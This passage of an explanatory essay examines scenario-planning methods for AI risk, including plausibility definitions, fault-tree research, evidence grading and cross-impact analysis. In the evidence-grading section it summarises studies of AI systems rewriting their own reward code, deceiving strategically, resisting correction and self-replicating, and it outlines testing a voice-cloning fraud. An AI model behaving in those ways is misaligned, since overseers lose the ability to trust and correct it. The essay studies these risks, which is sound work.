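A longer list still needs the extra line, and lists grow very quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Spending a minute on each, day and night, would take about eighteen and a half years. An eleventh five-value parameter would bring the number of combinations to almost 49 million.

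Convergence Analysis, an organisation that applies scenario planning to AI, describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which can be combined into 15,116,544 scenarios. They asked experts for forecasts on each parameter and used a computational method to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. The four scenarios therefore represent what the experts expected. A future that hardly any of them expected would probably be missing, even though it is among the 15 million.

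Hua and Belfield, who studied how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops, had fewer combinations (486) but still assessed the parameters one at a time. This takes 18 assessments instead of 486, but it misses effects that appear only in combination. On the grid, for example, a heatwave and an absent crew might do harm only when they coincide.

### Choosing a few that differ

Since nobody can write up millions of scenarios, the practical question is which handful to keep. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, want the handful to be diverse, so that it isn't several versions of one theme. Some earlier methods choose the combinations that are furthest apart, but Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that this can drop some values altogether, including ones that the participants thought important.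 Their own method works like this:

1. Experts rate every pair of values from −3 to 3, according to how well the two fit in the same scenario.
2. A computer averages the ratings within each combination and keeps the combinations with the best averages, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 of them.
3. It then looks for the smallest group of these that includes every value at least once. If several groups are equally small, it takes the one whose least consistent member is the most consistent.

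They applied the first two steps for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps vital supplies going in a crisis. Ten factors with four values each gave just over a million combinations, of which the computer kept 10,000. Four scenarios would have been enough to include every value, but the client wanted five, including some with values that weren't necessarily in any of the 10,000. So the team picked the five by hand, using a map on which similar combinations lie close together.

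The client had noticed a real weakness in the method, which removes odd combinations before searching for variety. A value that fits badly with most others can therefore be lost before the third step.

Including every value is also a weak form of coverage, as the twelve combinations for the grid show. Three scenarios are enough to include all seven values:

| Scenario | Agents' target | Weather | Staff who can take over |
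|---|---|---|---|
| The grid story | Reported outages | Heatwave | Nobody |
| A second scenario | Actual outages | Normal | Full team |
| A third scenario | Reported outages | Normal | One shift |

None of them combines a good target with nobody to take over. The Finnish case has 720 possible pairs of values from different factors. Each scenario contains 45 of these, so four scenarios could include all 40 values but at most 180 pairs, a quarter of the total. If the danger comes from two conditions occurring together, a set that is diverse in this sense will often miss it.

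### Taxonomies and hazard analysis

A taxonomy sorts dangers under headings, and it is easy to make one that leaves nothing out. For example, every possible disaster fits under either "somebody meant harm" or "nobody meant harm". Convergence Analysis considers it likely that a taxonomy by Hendrycks and colleagues, with the headings malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, includes every plausible route to an existential catastrophe from AI. This may well be right, but mostly because the headings are so broad. The grid story would probably fit under organisational risks, but nobody would have thought of the silent meters from that heading alone.

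A taxonomy makes gaps in a set of scenarios easy to see. A team with eleven scenarios of malicious use and none of organisational failure knows where to look next. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They strongly recommend taxonomies, perhaps for this reason, and value them as input to many other techniques.

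Hazard analysis helps analysts examine a category of risk in more depth. STPA, for example, requires them to check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. This gives them a finite list of questions, so they can see which ones they haven't answered. Two older techniques are fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes and then to the causes of those, and event trees, which trace an initial event forward to its possible results. Koessler and Schuett think these two may be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors as well as broken components. They advise companies to use several techniques together.

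### People don't miss the missing branches

Psychologists have also used fault trees to test whether people notice missing branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) did this with a tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches: battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

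People who saw the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and a total of about 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. The 39 cases should have moved to "all other problems" and raised it to about 47, but this group put only 14 there. They assigned most of the 39 cases to the branches they could still see.

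Fischhoff and colleagues found a milder form of the same insensitivity in experienced mechanics. When the researchers removed three branches, the mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. So expertise helped, but the mechanics repaired cars for a living and were judging a very common fault, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI systems escaping control.

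People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch of the tree into two. Adding detail to the branches had little effect. If readers of scenarios react the same way, a set with three scenarios about engineered pandemics and one about power grids will make pandemics look more important than a set with one of each, whatever the reason for the extra two.

A reader may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree put the main causes on it, and so expect "all other problems" to be small. This could explain at least part of the result. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. These were availability, meaning that causes people can't see don't come to mind, and ambiguity, which arises when a fault could belong to more than one branch. The explanations suggest different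 remedies. A warning that the list is incomplete might be enough if readers trust the author too much, but if the missing causes don't come to mind, someone has to supply them.

People in the experiments estimated shares of a familiar fault rather than reading stories about the future, so the size of the effect may differ for scenarios. But the results are directly relevant to Kaplan and Garrick's extra line, which is equivalent to an "all other problems" branch. Applying Bayes' theorem to that line requires a starting estimate, and these results suggest that people will set it too low.

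### What a systematic method covers

A systematic method can also miss possibilities, even though it doesn't rely on causes coming to mind. Morphological analysis produces every combination, but only of the parameters that somebody chose at the start. The twelve combinations for the grid don't include a parameter for whether meters report outages. Adding one with two values would make 24 combinations, so the list of twelve covered at most half of the possibilities, and nothing in it would have alerted the analyst to the gap. Convergence Analysis says that there is no single correct set of parameters, because the right choice depends on the scope and methods of the research.

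The system boundary limits STPA in the same way. If analysts draw it around the utility, they can check every command that passes between engineers, agents and switches without considering that the agents depend on a telephone network, which also needs electricity. Garrick's wishes for nuclear plants include several such things, among them neighbouring reactors, communications, drinking water and sabotage.

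Analysts can also miss things well inside the boundary. Garrick gives the example of Unit 1 at Fukushima, which lost its ability to remove heat from the reactor after the 2011 tsunami. He blames an incomplete understanding of how the valves' safety logic worked when other equipment had already failed. Any diagram of the plant would presumably have included those valves.

Garrick says incompleteness is the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even for nuclear plants, which people often consider the most mature case. He argues that analysts know how to do more complete assessments, and that they don't do them mainly because regulations don't require them and too many decision-makers are satisfied with compliance. He spent more than sixty years in the field and had an interest in its reputation, but this admission doesn't help that reputation. If he is right, some gaps in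 a set of AI scenarios will also exist because nobody funded the work to fill them.

Defenders of systematic methods can reply that a stated boundary at least shows where some of the gaps are. Carlucci and colleagues assumed in their study of gradual decline that nobody was working against the safeguards, so readers know it doesn't cover sabotage. The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons for leaving out whole groups of futures, so critics can challenge each reason. Someone who writes a single story forward from the present also leaves things out, but readers have no list of the omissions.

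This is a good reason to prefer a stated boundary, provided somebody looks beyond it. The people in the fault-tree experiment saw a branch labelled "all other problems" and still underestimated it. Checking a finished set for gaps may therefore work badly, because the checker has already seen what is in it. It would probably be better to ask a few people who know about grids, or about AI agents, to write down how things could go wrong before they read the scenarios, and then to compare the lists.

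## Plausibility and how it differs from probability

When people list the ways an AI-run grid could go wrong, some of their ideas won't be worth considering. Researchers most often sort such ideas by plausibility, and a scenario can be plausible without being likely.

A particular lottery ticket winning the jackpot is entirely plausible, because everyone knows how that would happen, even if the probability is one in fifty million. People can also estimate a probability without knowing how the event would come about. Someone who knows only that a third of a utility's software projects finish late can estimate that the next one has about a one-in-three chance of being late, with no idea what would cause the delay.

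If four scenarios describe incompatible ways of running the grid in 2035, their probabilities can't total more than 100%, so at least one of them must be 25% or lower. All four scenarios can still be plausible, and adding a fifth doesn't make the others less plausible.

Researchers agree less about what a judge should examine before calling a scenario plausible. At least four definitions of plausibility are in use, and a scenario can do well on one and badly on another.

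### A rule that rewards clear links

Wicke and colleagues assess plausibility by how a scenario connects its parts. A judge rates plausibility as high if the scenario explicitly links specific drivers to specific outcomes, and links both to their underlying assumptions. The rating is medium if the links are vague, and low if nothing connects the drivers to the outcomes.

The grid story does fairly well. The words "to save money" connect the savings to the use of agents, and a "so" connects the agents' training to the power cuts. But the reader has to work out that the outages last nine days because the staff have left, so one judge might rate the story high and a stricter one medium. Adding "because nobody is left who can take over, the outages last nine days" could secure the higher rating without adding any fact about grids. The thin version, "AI runs the grid and there are blackouts,"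 rates low, but a judge could reasonably raise it to medium if "and" were changed to "so".

The following invented scenario should get the top rating.

> Utilities let AI agents run their electricity grids to save money. Telephone lines can store spare electricity, so the agents keep the summer surplus there. A heatwave makes the lines expand, the electricity leaks out, and the districts that depend on it lose power for nine days.

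The scenario has specific drivers, a specific outcome and a stated assumption, with explicit links between them. The assumption is nonsense, since telephone lines can't store a grid's surplus electricity, but a judge applying the rule has no reason to mark the scenario down for that.

The rule is still useful because a judge can apply it without knowing anything about grids, and because nobody can check a link until the author has stated it.

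### Reasons, likelihood and fit

Wiek and colleagues (2013) use "plausible" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning, where a scenario is plausible if there is enough reason to hold that it could happen. The telephone-line story fails this test immediately. Whether the grid story passes depends on facts that someone could look up, such as whether any utility learns of outages only from its meters. The definition leaves open how much reason is enough, so two judges could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a scenario is plausible.

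Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) add likelihood to the definition. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, quote their view that plausibility captures "a combination of likelihood and judgments on the supporting knowledge". It makes sense to consider the two together because a probability of 1% looks the same whether it comes from decades of records or a quick guess. If knowledge is weak, a low probability is a poor reason to dismiss a disaster. On this definition, a judge might describe the grid story as "unlikely, but we know very little about it".

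It is less clear how to combine the two parts into one judgement. An outcome with a 10% probability and weak knowledge behind it could be more or less plausible than one with a 2% probability and strong knowledge behind it. Someone who adopts this definition also has to give up the idea that plausibility and probability are separate, because plausibility now includes probability.

*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes how people judge plausibility in practice, which may differ from how they should. The paper's theory is that people find a story plausible if it fits what they already know. A story fits well when several independent pieces of knowledge support it and it needs no complicated explanation and little conjecture. For example, a story in which a balloon lands on a pin and bursts fits well, but one in which the balloon melts fits badly because the reader has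 to suppose that the pin was very hot.

Connell and Keane also wrote a computer program that rates the plausibility of two-sentence stories from 0 to 10. If a story says that a pack of hounds saw a fox and then growled, the program searches its stored knowledge for reasons why a dog might growl. It finds that the dogs might be hunting, or that some other animal might have turned up, but it marks the second reason as conjecture because the story doesn't mention another animal. Well-supported reasons raise the rating, and long or conjectural ones lower it. The program's ratings corresponded closely to people's.

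If plausibility means fit with what a reader already knows, it depends on the reader as well as the story. Much of the grid story fits what an ordinary reader knows. Heatwaves strain grids, companies cut staff to save money, and people meet targets in ways their managers never intended. But the chain of events is long, and few readers have experience of AI agents with the authority to disconnect a district. So the public would probably give the story a middling rating, while a metering engineer might rate it much higher or much lower.

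### Whether "plausible" means more than "probable"

Scenario planners often ask for plausible futures instead of probable ones because they want people to think beyond the past. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" has this effect. They took one stage of the intuitive logics method, in which a group describes two extreme outcomes for a cluster of forces, and gave it to 264 people with university degrees, who each worked alone online for about 20 minutes.

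Each person saw diagrams of the factors affecting COVID-19 deaths in England and UK house prices, with a current figure for each (2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244). They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Each group was told to give either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values, combining the results for simple and complex diagrams. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect.

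| Wording | House prices | COVID-19 deaths a month |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

For house prices, the "surprising" range was roughly twice as wide as the "plausible" range, which was only about a fifth wider than the "probable" range. The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for house prices (p = 0.039) but not for deaths (p = 0.102). Both p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08 for house prices. With roughly 88 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a small real difference, and the "plausible" ranges were somewhat wider than the "probable" ones on both subjects.

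The result for deaths is weaker than the averages suggest, and much weaker than the result for house prices. Among people who saw the simple diagram and gave "surprising" values, the standard deviation of the range was about 124,000, three times the average, so a few people must have given very large figures. The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would also narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test.

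Participants also rated how well eleven statements described the word they had worked with. Answers from the "plausible" group separated statements about a coherent, compelling story from statements about likelihood. So people may understand that the words differ and still give similar numbers for both. The participants weren't experts, and discussion in a real workshop, which can last several days, might widen the range. But a facilitator shouldn't expect the word "plausible" to do much to get people to consider extremes.

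### Making a story seem plausible

If Connell and Keane are right, a story should seem more plausible to readers who have worked out how its events connect. Connell tested this on unrelated events in *Making the Implausible Plausible*. She wrote twenty pairs of causes and effects and shuffled the effects among the causes, so that a surgeon's operation might come before a flickering candle. Thirty-six students decided whether each pair was plausible. One group answered straight away, another first wrote down how long after the first event the second happened, and a third first wrote down why the second event happened.

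The students who answered straight away accepted 31% of the pairs. Those who gave a time accepted 42%, and those who gave a cause accepted 65%. Another 36 students rated the same pairs from 0 to 10, with averages of 3.5 without a question, 5.0 with a time and 5.2 with a cause. Explaining the events made them moderately plausible, but less plausible than ordinary pairs of cause and effect, which had averaged 7.8 in earlier work.

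Connell gave the students no evidence that the events were connected, so they made up the connections themselves. In her example, a teacher misspells a word, steps back to look at it and bumps into a vase. Each group had only twelve students, and the question was somewhat ambiguous. Some students may have judged whether both events could easily happen, which can be true of unrelated events, rather than whether the events were connected.

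A scenario writer spends days on the question that Connell put to the third group, so the writer probably finds the scenario more plausible than they should. Looking for a cause does sometimes turn up a real one. Connell suggests that people who aren't asked for a connection make little effort to find one, so the first group may have been too quick to reject some pairs. But writers can't tell from the feeling of having explained something whether the cause they found is real.

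Readers can also get explanations from someone else. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025), in *Everything is Plausible*, took 100 everyday questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote a reason for and a reason against every answer. People recruited online then rated the answers from 1 to 5, with the reason for, the reason against or both in front of them. Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no reasons. The averages over all 100 questions are:

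| What people saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Reason for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Reason against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

A reason in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by about half a point but lowered the ratings of right ones, perhaps because arguing that an answer is plausible suggests that it is only plausible. The last column, which seems the most important for scenarios, shows that reasons of any kind narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, so people became worse at telling them apart. Some of this could be due to differences between the people in the two studies, and everyday questions are very different from forecasts about AI.

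Palta and colleagues had 17 language models, all from early 2025 or before, rate the same answers. Reasons in favour of a wrong answer raised the models' ratings of it by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. This effect is probably a bigger concern when a language model grades scenarios than when people do.

The rating scale runs from "impossible" through "technically possible", "plausible" and "likely" to "very likely", so "plausible" is just a middling degree of likelihood. The people in the COVID-19 and house-price experiment treated the word in roughly the same way.

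### Grading the evidence for loss of control

A scenario is a long argument for something, so asking readers how plausible they find it risks the effects that Connell and Palta measured. The alternative is to grade the evidence for the scenario's assumptions. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did this for loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They discuss the definition by Glette-Iversen and colleagues but leave out likelihood, because studies of AI in this area rarely give probabilities. Their grades combine the quality of the evidence with its direction, for or against.

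They chose eight properties that the literature connects with AI systems escaping control, and 19 studies that had tested for them. Three members of the team rated each study on three questions:

- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the property, or something else, such as the model's memory of its training data?
- **Content validity:** does it cover the whole property or only a narrow part?
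- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the laboratory?

The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A study with one or more "insufficient" ratings counts as speculative. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings makes the property highly plausible if it found the property, and highly implausible if it didn't. The remaining studies make it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

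For example, Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. The models sometimes then rewrote the code that calculated their rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training didn't eliminate it. The study got "proceed with caution" on all three questions, partly because the training was artificial, so it counts as weakly plausible evidence of reward hacking.

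Uuk and colleagues then graded each property by combining the studies on it. A property is highly plausible if at least one study supports that grade and no study rated better than speculative contradicts it. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence is weakly plausible and most of the evidence agrees. It is speculative if all the studies are, or if they conflict in roughly equal numbers. The same rules apply in reverse to the implausible grades.

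| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Grade | Grade with strict and with generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only suits training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
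| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative; weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible; weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible; highly plausible |

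Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This label summarizes the eight grades but isn't calculated from them, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. They stress that it doesn't mean the risk is low. In most of the studies, researchers found what they were looking for, and the grades are weak because of how they tested for it.

The grades are coarse. Strategic deception has seven studies and goal misgeneralisation has one, yet both are graded weakly plausible. The rule about a single "insufficient" rating also discards a lot of evidence. Three studies that found agency, situational awareness or strategic deception were labelled "speculative" because they were rated "insufficient" on construct validity, although their other two ratings were no worse than those of studies that count. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that a positive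 finding from a somewhat artificial test can end up with the same label as no evidence.

All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and at least two agreed on nearly all the others. But 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so much of this agreement could be due to chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one standard measure that corrects for chance gives 0.24, and another that is more reliable when ratings are this lopsided gives 0.67. A rating scale doesn't distinguish good studies from mediocre ones very well when four out of five ratings are the same.

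The team also had language models list possible validity problems in each study. The raters made their own assessments first and then used the lists to refine them, but no strict rule separated the two steps. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, reasons against an answer lowered people's ratings whether or not the answer was right. The lists may have lowered the raters' assessments in a similar way, though nobody has measured this.

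The evidence is also old by the standards of the field. The team stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades don't reflect the incidents of 2026. The finding that situational awareness is weakly implausible in those models is weak evidence about newer ones, especially because this was the only grade that changed direction depending on how strict the raters were.

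The eight grades are also limited in scope. Uuk and colleagues considered only systems that seek power and resist correction without anyone intending it. They left out passive loss of control, so the grades are of little help in judging whether something like the grid story could happen.

Researchers can't responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the internet, so the evidence on the most dangerous properties may never generalise well to the real world. Such evidence can still earn the top grade under these rules, because two "reasonable" ratings out of three are enough. One study's evidence against situational awareness received that grade with only a "proceed with caution" rating for external validity. Better laboratory tests could therefore raise several grades without dangerous experiments.

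### Three stages for misuse

Misuse is easier to test because researchers can try the harmful task themselves, or something close to it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the work into plausibility (whether an AI system can be used for a particular harmful purpose at all), performance (how well it does the job) and observed use (whether anyone uses it that way in practice). They intend the answers to help judge how likely the misuse is.

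Suppose a fraud group wants to imitate people's relatives over the phone and ask for money, using a speech model that anyone can download. Analysts have to think of this misuse before they can assess it. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for misuses by asking experts, studying past incidents with older technology, going through taxonomies and building threat models.

At the plausibility stage, one success is enough. The testers first list the skills that the fraud requires, such as imitating a voice from a short recording and answering questions without a long pause, and decide what would count as success. Then they test the model on colleagues who have agreed to take part. They don't need to commit fraud, because a model that can hold a harmless conversation in the voice of someone's sister can presumably also ask for money in that voice.

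A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The testers may have used the wrong instructions, or the model may need extra training that the fraud group would be willing to give it. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and suggest a safety margin. If the model comes close enough that further training could plausibly make it succeed, the testers should treat the misuse as plausible. The margin is especially important for a downloadable model, because the group can retrain its copy and remove any safeguards.

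At the performance stage, testers ask whether the group would gain anything by using the model. They could compare it with a human caller who doesn't imitate anyone. Suppose the human caller costs $3 a call and succeeds twice in 100 calls, while the model costs 10 cents a call and succeeds once. Each success then costs $150 with the human and $10 with the model. The model succeeds half as often, but a group with plenty of numbers to call would still prefer it. The comparison would also have to include the cost of setting up the model and any extra risk of getting caught.

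Leaving out the comparison can make a weak result look alarming. Goldstein and Sastry describe an exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result attracted policymakers' attention, but the exercise didn't test whether a search engine would have helped just as much. Later studies that measured the added help had less clear results. Testers also face ethical limits at this stage. They can't give the model to real criminals and measure the harm, so they have to estimate it using volunteers, who may be more suspicious or more patient than someone who answers the phone at home.

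At the stage of observed use, investigators look for real cases and ask what the model did, who used it and how often. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, but nobody can monitor a downloaded copy this way. For downloaded copies, investigators would have to rely on recordings from victims, discussions on criminal forums, journalism and incident databases. These sources mostly reveal groups that made mistakes, so they will probably miss the most competent ones.

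Real use may also differ from what the testers expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing. The fraud group might similarly find the model most useful for choosing victims or writing scripts, and have people make the calls. That would be a reason to test a different misuse.

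Goldstein and Sastry use "plausible" differently from the grades for loss of control. For them, a system that has done something once could plausibly do it for a malicious user. Several deception studies showed a model deceiving someone in a test, which would pass Goldstein and Sastry's first stage. Uuk and colleagues call the same kind of evidence weakly plausible because the tests were artificial. A policymaker who reads that voice fraud is "plausible" and loss of control only "weakly plausible" could be seeing a difference that comes entirely from the two scales.

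### The case for surprise and the case for a filter

Derbyshire and colleagues object to plausibility as a criterion because it favours the familiar. They cite research in which participants in scenario planning judged a scenario by "what has gone on before". Connell and Keane's theory explains why people would do this. The tendency is a particular problem for AI scenarios, because voice fraud resembles frauds that everyone has heard of, while nobody has lived through an AI system permanently escaping control. If readers choose scenarios by how plausible they seem, the set will contain too many about misuse and too few about loss of control, whatever the real risks are.

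But without a criterion such as plausibility, any story counts, including the one about telephone lines. Uuk and colleagues point out that a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Surprise can't replace plausibility as the criterion, because the telephone-line story is very surprising. The experiment also measured only how wide people's ranges were, and a wider range isn't necessarily better. Someone who expects between zero and a million deaths a month will hardly ever be surprised, but that range won't help them decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

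Each side seems right about a different stage of the work. Derbyshire and colleagues want to change the wording used when people imagine extreme outcomes, and their results support this. The argument about limited resources applies later, when someone has to choose which scenarios to develop. The two positions still conflict somewhat, because a judge who relies on familiarity when choosing will discard whatever the new wording added.

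Judges can reduce this problem by asking for evidence about each assumption instead of relying on their impression of the whole story. Separate labels for scenarios that contradict the evidence and scenarios that nobody has tested also help. Uuk and colleagues call the first kind "implausible" and the second "speculative", although they also use "speculative" when the evidence conflicts. On a scale of high, medium and low, an untested idea and a refuted one could both be rated low.

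A judge can count the claim about the telephone lines as refuted. The claim about the silent meters is untested, and the judge could check it by asking a few utilities how they find out that a district has lost power. If they all have ways that don't depend on the meters, the grid scenario needs a different mechanism.

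## Coherence, and why a consistent story can be unlikely

The telephone-line story is wrong about electricity, but its sentences don't contradict each other. Coherence is how well the parts of a scenario fit together, so a judge can start checking it without knowing anything about power grids.

### Counting contradictions

Wicke and colleagues rate a scenario's coherence as high if it contains no contradictions, medium if it contains one, and low if it contains more than one. The grid story, the telephone-line story and the thin version all rate high, although the thin version is too short to contradict itself easily. Nearly every scenario in the refugee experiment also rated high.

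Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the end of the grid story:

> On the third day, the night shift takes over from the agents and reconnects the hospitals by hand.

The new sentence sounds sensible, so a reader could easily miss the problem. Listing the story's claims and comparing them two at a time is more reliable. The original story has about seven claims: agents run the grids, engineers stop checking, the developers chose reported outages as the target, the agents cut off districts in a heatwave, the staff who could take over have left, the outages last nine days, and hospitals move patients. Seven claims make 21 pairs, and the new sentence adds seven more. It conflicts with the claim that the staff have left, so the rating drops to medium. It doesn't have to conflict with the claim that the outages last nine days, because other districts could stay dark after the hospitals have power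 again.

Checking claims in pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three claims. Suppose the story said that agents can't disconnect a district without an engineer's approval, and that every engineer had left before the heatwave. These two claims are compatible with each other, and each is compatible with the power cuts, but together they make the power cuts impossible.

The rule also doesn't account for how much each contradiction matters. Two wrong dates would lower a scenario to "low", although the author could correct them in a minute. The contradiction about the night shift lowers the rating by only one level, but the missing staff are the reason the outages last so long, so fixing it might mean rewriting the ending. Wicke and colleagues describe coherence as the logical flow of the argument, but their levels only count contradictions, so a list of unrelated statements would get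 the top rating.

### Comparing factors two at a time

Morphological analysis, which combines the possible values of several factors, needs a quick way to discard contradictory combinations. The usual one is cross-consistency assessment, which Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains in detail. A small invented case about AI could start with this table:

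| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Slow | Steady | Fast |
| Number of leading developers | One | A few | Many |
| Access to the leading models | In-house only | Through the developer's service | Anyone can download them |
| Oversight | None | Developers report their tests | A regulator decides who may use the leading models |

Four factors with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The factors form six pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so the group has 54 pairs of values to judge. Ruling out one pair of values removes nine combinations, because the other two factors can still take any of their values.

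Judging 54 pairs instead of 81 combinations saves little work, but the saving grows quickly as factors and values are added. Nine factors with four values each have 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs.

The group first asks whether each pair of factors is directly connected. If it is, the group asks whether each value of one factor can coexist with each value of the other, and marks each combination as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible. Ritchey also wants the group to record its reasons right away, and to distinguish between logical contradictions, conflicts with what people know about the world, and things people think ought not to happen.

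In the AI case, "anyone can download them" logically contradicts "a regulator decides who may use the leading models", which removes nine combinations. The group might also rule out fast progress with many leading developers, because few companies could afford to keep up. This is a disputable judgement about the world. It rules out nine combinations, one of which is already gone, so 64 remain.

Fast progress without oversight occurs in some of the loss-of-control scenarios that the group most needs to examine. Some members may want to rule it out because no responsible government would allow it. That rule could be useful when designing a policy, but here it would exclude those scenarios.

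Ritchey also warns against treating an indirect connection as a direct one. It would be a mistake, for example, to rule out many developers alongside a strong regulator on the grounds that, with many developers, somebody always publishes a model, and nobody can control a published model. The table already covers access. Ruling out this pair as well removes four more combinations that aren't contradictory, all with slow or steady progress, in which many developers exist, none of them publishes its leading model, and the regulator does its job.

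Ritchey (2022) says in *General Morphological Analysis* that this technique can reduce a typical set of combinations by 90% or even 99%. The set in the AI case shrank by only 21%, which isn't necessarily a fault. Ritchey notes in an earlier paper that models of the long-term future often stay large because people can't confidently exclude much. A group that cuts 81 AI futures to three may have treated futures it merely didn't expect as impossible.

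The assessment is also good at exposing vague definitions, and Ritchey calls it a "garbage detector". The published method of the Centre for Future Generations has two examples, both in the same exclusion. The Centre ruled out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all competitors, with a narrow American lead over China when there is no international safety agreement. Its table defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which conflicts with an American front-runner, but its explanation of the exclusion describes the same lead as at least a year, which does not. The table's definition also allows a Chinese front-runner, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

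The other example is a rule that excludes scenarios in which powerful models can be downloaded but large-scale misuse doesn't occur. The values the Centre lists for this rule describe guardrails that fail. Taken literally, they would remove the scenarios with misuse and keep those without it. This is probably a mistake in the write-up.

### Whether the factors support one another

Cross-consistency assessment asks whether two things can coexist, and leaves out whether either makes the other more likely. Cross-impact balance adds this. As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes it, experts rate how strongly each value of one factor promotes or restricts each value of another, usually from −3 to 3. The analyst then takes a scenario and adds up the ratings. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other value has a higher total than the one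 in the scenario:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every value l

Here zᵢ is the value of factor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the experts' rating of its effect on value l of factor j.

Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who each approve of a proposal, reject it or are indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. In one combination, Tom is indifferent, Helen approves and Max rejects. Helen's approval adds 3 to Tom's total for approving, and Max's rejection subtracts 2. The total is 1, compared with 0 for staying indifferent, so Tom should approve, and the combination is inconsistent. Only two of the 243 are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max approve while the other three reject.

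The AI case shows how this test differs from the previous one. Take a scenario with fast progress, a few leading developers, no oversight, and access through the developers' services. It contains neither of the pairs that the group had good reason to rule out. Suppose experts rate the influences on access like this:

| Influence | In-house only | Through the developer's service | Anyone can download |
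|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| A few leading developers | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| No oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | +1 | −3 |

The experts think competition pushes companies to sell access, but that fast progress gives them a stronger reason to keep their best models for their own research. In-house use has the highest total, so the scenario fails. Changing access to "in-house only" fixes this, but the analyst must then recheck the other factors, because the change may have removed support for one of them. In Weimer-Jehle's example, one failing combination needs five rounds of such changes before it settles.

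The result depends on the ratings. If the experts had given fast progress +1, 0 and −1, the totals would be 0, +2 and −2, and access through a service would pass. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) describes consistent scenarios as products of "a particular panel's collective judgement" and not as measured equilibria. Multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change which scenarios pass, but stretching the scale unevenly can, so it matters whether the experts mean a 3 to be three times as strong as a 1. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) adds shocks to the calculation to test how well consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the experts' judgements.

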